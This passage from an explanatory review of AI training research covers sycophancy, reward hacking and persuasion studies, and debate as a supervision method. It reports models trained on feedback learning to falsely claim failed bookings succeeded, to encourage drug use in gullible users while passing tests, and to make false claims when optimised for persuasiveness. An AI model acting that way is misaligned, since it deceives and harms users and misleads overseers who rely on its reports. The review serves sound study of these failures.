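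In one set of conversations, similar to Lang and colleagues' example, users asked for a flight or a ticket, and the booking tool failed in a way they couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another set, users wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.

The researchers then divided these users into two groups. Users in the first group had descriptions suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. Users in the second group rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

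An average over all users would make this error look neutral. If the advice is normally worth 8 and the harmful version given to the 2% is worth −2, average value falls by only 0.2. Standard tests can miss the error for the same reason. With 2% of users in the gullible group, the trained model's scores on tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

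Attempts to prevent the behaviour partly worked. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores.

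These experiments support the view that exploited errors reduce value, and the link is direct because the users reward the same advice that hurts them. But the researchers designed the conversations so that harmful answers would often get the highest ratings. The experiments therefore show that training can find such errors when they exist, but not how many real users behave like the simulated ones. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't target that annotator's weaknesses. Carroll worked on both this paper and the critique of Wen and colleagues, which makes the same distinction between users and paid annotators. In the critique, he and his co-authors accept that training on user feedback has misled people in real products, but doubt that the reading experiment reveals much about training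 on annotators' feedback.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known product case. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

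OpenAI's concerns included the model validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, which are harmful, not just irritating. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurement of how much worse off users were. A compliment at the start of the answer probably made no difference for most requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet formula, but the same error could be dangerous for someone thinking of stopping their medication.

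Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both ratings and effects in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In two experiments, about 1,600 participants read or discussed advice about interpersonal conflicts. Those who got sycophantic answers rated them as better and were more willing to use the model again. They also became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. This points towards harm if making peace was the better course. However, some participants may have been in the right, and the study recorded what they intended to do, not how the conflicts ended.

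### Votes on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena later became LMArena, whose rankings developers use to advertise their models. In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported an LMArena score of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place. Meta had earned that score with an experimental version tuned for conversation, but released a different one. The released version ranked around thirtieth when LMArena added it.

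LMArena also publishes rankings with a correction for style. It adds features such as an answer's length and its use of headings, bold type and lists to the Bradley-Terry formula, so a vote for the longer answer counts partly as a vote for length. With this correction, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth. The correction can't account for everything voters liked, since cheerfulness and flattery aren't among the features. It may also take away credit a model deserves, because some answers are longer for a good reason.

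The case shows how far votes can differ between two versions of a model that share a name. LMArena had no measure of true value to compare with the votes, so we can't tell from this case how much of the difference was error. The experimental version may have been a better conversational partner, a worse source of information, or both.

### Students' ratings of their teachers

Universities have collected student ratings of teachers for much longer than AI developers have collected ratings, and they can compare those ratings with exam results. Many courses have several sections that take the same exam but have different teachers. Earlier reviews of such courses found that sections with highly rated teachers did moderately better. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) found that this result came from small studies and a tendency to publish positive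 findings. The large studies showed little or no relationship between ratings and learning.

If ratings and learning are unrelated, hiring only highly rated teachers leaves average learning unchanged. But this holds only if teachers don't change how they teach to get better ratings. A teacher who wants better ratings might give easier homework, which would reduce learning, or clearer explanations, which would increase it, and comparing teachers with each other can't show which of these happens.

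Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, followed students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns them to professors at random and requires them to take more advanced courses in the same subjects later. Professors whose students did especially well in the first course got better ratings, but their students did worse in the later courses, possibly because these professors taught more narrowly to the first exam. A study that stopped at the first exam would therefore have suggested that students rate their teachers accurately.

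## Persuasiveness with and without truth

Persuasiveness is the 2023 argument's first example of a property that inflates a rating without changing value. Here it means the power to raise a rater's confidence in a claim. Its effects have to be measured separately for true and false claims, because a rater usually gains from believing a true claim and loses from believing a false one.

### Approval of true and false claims

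Suppose a model makes 200 claims, half of them true, and training then makes it more persuasive without changing the claims.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that raters approve | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False claims that raters approve | 40 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| All approved claims | 110 | 165 |
| True share of approved claims | 64% | 55% |

After optimisation, raters approve more true claims and more false ones, but an approved claim is less likely to be true. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the odds that an approved claim is true are the approval rate for true claims divided by the rate for false ones. Those odds fall from 1.75 to 1.2.

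As in the programming test by Wen and colleagues, the error is neutral if V measures only accuracy, but it may not be if people act on what they approve. After the training, people hold 20 more true beliefs and 35 more false ones. If a true belief earns them 1 point and a false one loses them 1 point, their total falls from 30 to 15. With true beliefs still earning 1 point, the training helps them only if a false belief loses them less than about 0.57 points.

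Persuasion can lower the share of approved claims that are true even if it raises the odds of approval equally for true and false claims. Suppose a confident tone triples those odds, which is equivalent to adding 1.1 points of reward in a Bradley-Terry model. Raters then approve 87.5% of the true claims and 67% of the false ones, and the true share of approved claims falls from 64% to 57%. True claims gain less because raters already approved most of them. In the limit, raters approve every claim, so approval carries no information about truth.

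The tone does no such damage when a rater compares a true claim and a false claim that both have it, because the 1.1 points cancel. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the rater picks the true claim 78% of the time, the same as when neither claim has the tone.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran an experiment that resembles the table. Participants answered ten two-choice questions while chatting with a persuader, and earned money for correct answers. For each question, the persuader argued for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random. The persuader was either a person who earned money for succeeding or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

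| Persuader | Participants who followed correct advice | Participants who followed wrong advice | Correct share of the advice they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 66% |

The last column assumes equal amounts of correct and wrong advice. Claude persuaded more people than the human persuaders did, by 3 points when the advice was correct and by 10 points when it was wrong. Participants who worked alone got 70.2% of questions right. Averaged over the two kinds of advice, those with human persuaders also got 70.2% right, and those with Claude got 68.8%. On two-choice questions, accuracy under correct advice should equal the rate of following that advice, but the paper's accuracy figures are lower, so small differences deserve caution.

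Participants became warier. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers showed no clear decline. Misleading the same people repeatedly therefore becomes less effective, at least when they can sometimes tell they are being misled.

### Quantity of claims

Recent experiments suggest that AI models persuade mainly by making many factual claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with crowdworkers, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. Each persuader tried to change a stranger's opinion on a UK policy in a text conversation. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters on a 100-point scale.

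That advantage vanished when the researchers held the models to human typing speeds and message lengths, even against debaters who had practised on the AI that beat them. These limits reduced the models' checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

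Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. These results are correlational, and the limit on the models changed speed and length as well as the number of claims. But the results support the view that persuasiveness is unrelated to accuracy, because a listener who can't recognise a false claim gives it as much weight as a true one.

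Optimising for ratings from such listeners does not favour false claims over true ones, but it does not discourage false claims when true ones run out. Adding claims can therefore change an answer's accuracy, unlike changing its tone.

### Persuasion that costs accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments that measured how accurate models' claims were as the models became more persuasive. About 77,000 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 models about political issues. A model with web search then checked more than 466,000 claims, and its verdicts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

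One method was best-of-n, which generated at least 12 replies at each turn and used a reward model to choose the one predicted to change someone's opinion the most. The researchers also fine-tuned models on the most persuasive earlier conversations and explicitly told one model to use fabricated information.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies by reward model (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
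| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 points, not significant | +4.9 points |
| Instruction to fabricate (Llama 405B) | −0.7 points, not significant | −2.5 points |

A prompt asking for facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight the researchers tried. With it, only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

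False claims might have caused the extra persuasion or merely accompanied it. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because the instruction to fabricate didn't make the model more persuasive. That test is weak, since the instruction lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. After accounting for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion.

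Selecting for persuasion produces false claims even if they are only a by-product. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages over all conditions were 5.6 claims, with 16.0% inaccurate. So a listener heard roughly seven false claims instead of one, but also about 15 accurate claims instead of five. Whether that leaves the listener better informed depends on which claims they remember and how much the false ones matter. If the false claims are a by-product, developers may be able to remove them without losing much persuasiveness. The fine-tuned Llama models offer some support for this, as they became more accurate and no less persuasive.

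El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, directly on an audience's choices. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, who chose between pairs of texts and explained their choices. In the version of the training shown here, the models learned both to write the winning texts and to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the models' texts for misstatements.

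| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Texts with misstatements, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

Misstatements became more common in five of the six cases and rarer in the other. The paper describes Qwen's result on social media as a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which is correct but amounts to about 3 more posts in 100. (For sales and elections, its abstract also pairs gains from one training run with misstatements from another.)

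Such small increases can't explain most of the gain in win rate. If the 3 extra false posts in 100 would otherwise have won half the time and now always win, they would add about 1.6 points to Qwen's win rate, which rose by 7.5. Unless GPT-4o overlooked many false posts, most of the gain came from something else that persuaded the audience, and inaccuracy rose as a side effect.

These results are limited because the audience was simulated, but human preferences matched the simulated ones in one case. When El and Zou showed participants pairs of sales pitches by Llama, the participants preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time.

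### Misleading people with true facts

A model can also mislead people without making false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked roughly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after a model argued for or against it. An automated check with web access classified 91% of the theories as false. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

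| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief after arguments for the theory | Change in belief after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When allowed to lie, the model was about as effective at convincing people of the theories as at dissuading them. Instructing it to be truthful made it almost two-thirds less effective at convincing people but had little effect on how well it dissuaded them. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model was told to argue for a theory but didn't, and often argued against it instead. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard version's.

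The number of relevant factual claims stayed at about 12 per conversation in all three experiments, so it doesn't explain this drop. A more likely reason is that true facts usually support a false theory less strongly than invented ones do. Truth can therefore have an advantage even with listeners who never check anything, if something stops the model from inventing evidence.

The advantage is incomplete, since arguments for a theory still raised belief by 11.5 points in the quarter of the standard model's conversations with the highest accuracy. A model can choose suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them. Counting false claims doesn't detect this, so if V is meant to include accuracy, it has to cover the overall impression as well as each sentence.

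The problem didn't show up in the ratings either. In the first experiment, participants gave higher ratings to the conversations that left them more mistaken. They rated the strength of the arguments for the theories 4.1 out of 5 on average, and the arguments against them 3.8. They also thought the model arguing for the theories had given them more new information. Some of this may be because people prefer an assistant that agrees with them, as participants had chosen theories they found partly credible.

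### The effect of an opponent

Inventing evidence raises a model's rating only if exposure is unlikely enough. Suppose an answer has room for ten claims and the model can supply only six good true ones. Each claim the rater believes adds 1 point to the rating, and each exposed falsehood subtracts 3. Filling the four empty places with invented claims raises the rating on average if the chance of exposure is below 25%. Above that, leaving them empty gives a higher rating. An opponent who knows the evidence and wants to win makes exposure much more likely, while a true claim that anyone can look up is easy to defend.

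Debate, a proposed method of supervising AI, relies on this. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on hard questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read and the judge couldn't. A program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly, and the judge was told to trust only those. For comparison, a single adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

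| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

They then made the models more persuasive, mainly through best-of-n sampling, in which a model wrote up to 32 arguments and another model chose the one it predicted would sway the judge most. This selection never used the correct answers. The judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as single advisers did.

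When an adviser is right half the time, the judge's accuracy falls if optimisation increases approval of wrong advice more than approval of correct advice. A judge who follows correct advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time is right in 65% of cases. If those rates rise to 90% and 75%, the judge is right in 57.5% of cases, and a judge who always follows the adviser is right in 50%. Khan and colleagues found that optimisation helped wrong advisers more than right ones. They suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

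In a debate, an equal gain for both sides would leave accuracy unchanged. Since accuracy rose, optimisation must have helped the correct side more. The quotations probably explain much of this, because the story contained better evidence for the right answer. When the researchers removed the quotations, judges became less accurate. With only quotations, judges did better than with both quotations and arguments.

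This is the best evidence that optimising for persuasiveness can raise true value, but it comes from a favourable setting in which debaters could quote from a text. Khan and colleagues expect that without one, a debater on the wrong side could make up a different story and the judge couldn't tell. The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was also measured only with AI judges, because the human trials used debaters of only one strength.

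Later studies support debate's advantage over a single adviser in some settings but not in others. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, the single adviser lowered accuracy by 7.5 points.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems whose answers a program can check. One model proposed an answer and another criticised it. The criticism helped the judge only if the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In two pairings of models that didn't meet these conditions, debate had no measurable effect. Judges in those pairings checked far less when there was a critic, and took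 its objections on trust. Where debate worked, a single independent critique gave most of the benefit, so the back-and-forth mattered less than having a critic look for mistakes.

A judge's existing beliefs can also override the evidence. In one experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 either sound or mistaken beliefs before it judged. Debate moved it further towards whatever it already believed. In one version, accuracy rose by 7.6 points for judges with sound beliefs and fell by 9.1 points for those with mistaken ones.

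*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) finds that models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour. This helps the judge when the models are right, but if both debaters share a mistaken belief, the one arguing for the true answer is at a disadvantage.

### When persuasiveness is a neutral error

Whether a loss of accuracy counts as a loss of true value depends on what the rating is for. Accuracy is part of V for a medical answer, a news summary or advice to a judge. For an advertisement, V might be sales by the seller's standard, which doesn't count the customer's false belief. When Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 ask people for donations to Save the Children, it raised 14.7 pence more per person, out of a possible £1, than professional canvassers did. If the purpose was to raise money, that persuasion was the value, not an error.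 Donors might prefer a standard that also counts whether they gave for good reasons.

False beliefs also do less damage if they fade or don't affect what people do. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the last experiment by Costello and colleagues, arguments against a conspiracy theory greatly changed what participants said they would post about it, while arguments for the theory had little effect. However, those were mock posts, and someone who stops taking a medicine because of a false belief may be harmed well before the belief fades.

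Persuasiveness is a neutral error if it changes only how an output sounds and nobody relies on the rater's approval to decide what to believe or do. Presenting an unchanged plan in a confident tone can meet the first condition, but in conversation, current models persuade largely by adding claims. If raters can't check those claims and inventing evidence is easier than finding it, optimising for approval will tend to lower accuracy. Optimising for approval can favour the truth if an opponent can expose inventions and the judge can verify the evidence.

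In the 2023 example, a single AI adviser writes a safety plan. Many of the plan's claims would be about systems that nobody has built yet, so the overseer couldn't simply look them up. If the optimiser can add reassuring claims about tests or safeguards, persuasiveness is unlikely to stay neutral, because the overseer may approve a plan that depends on those claims.
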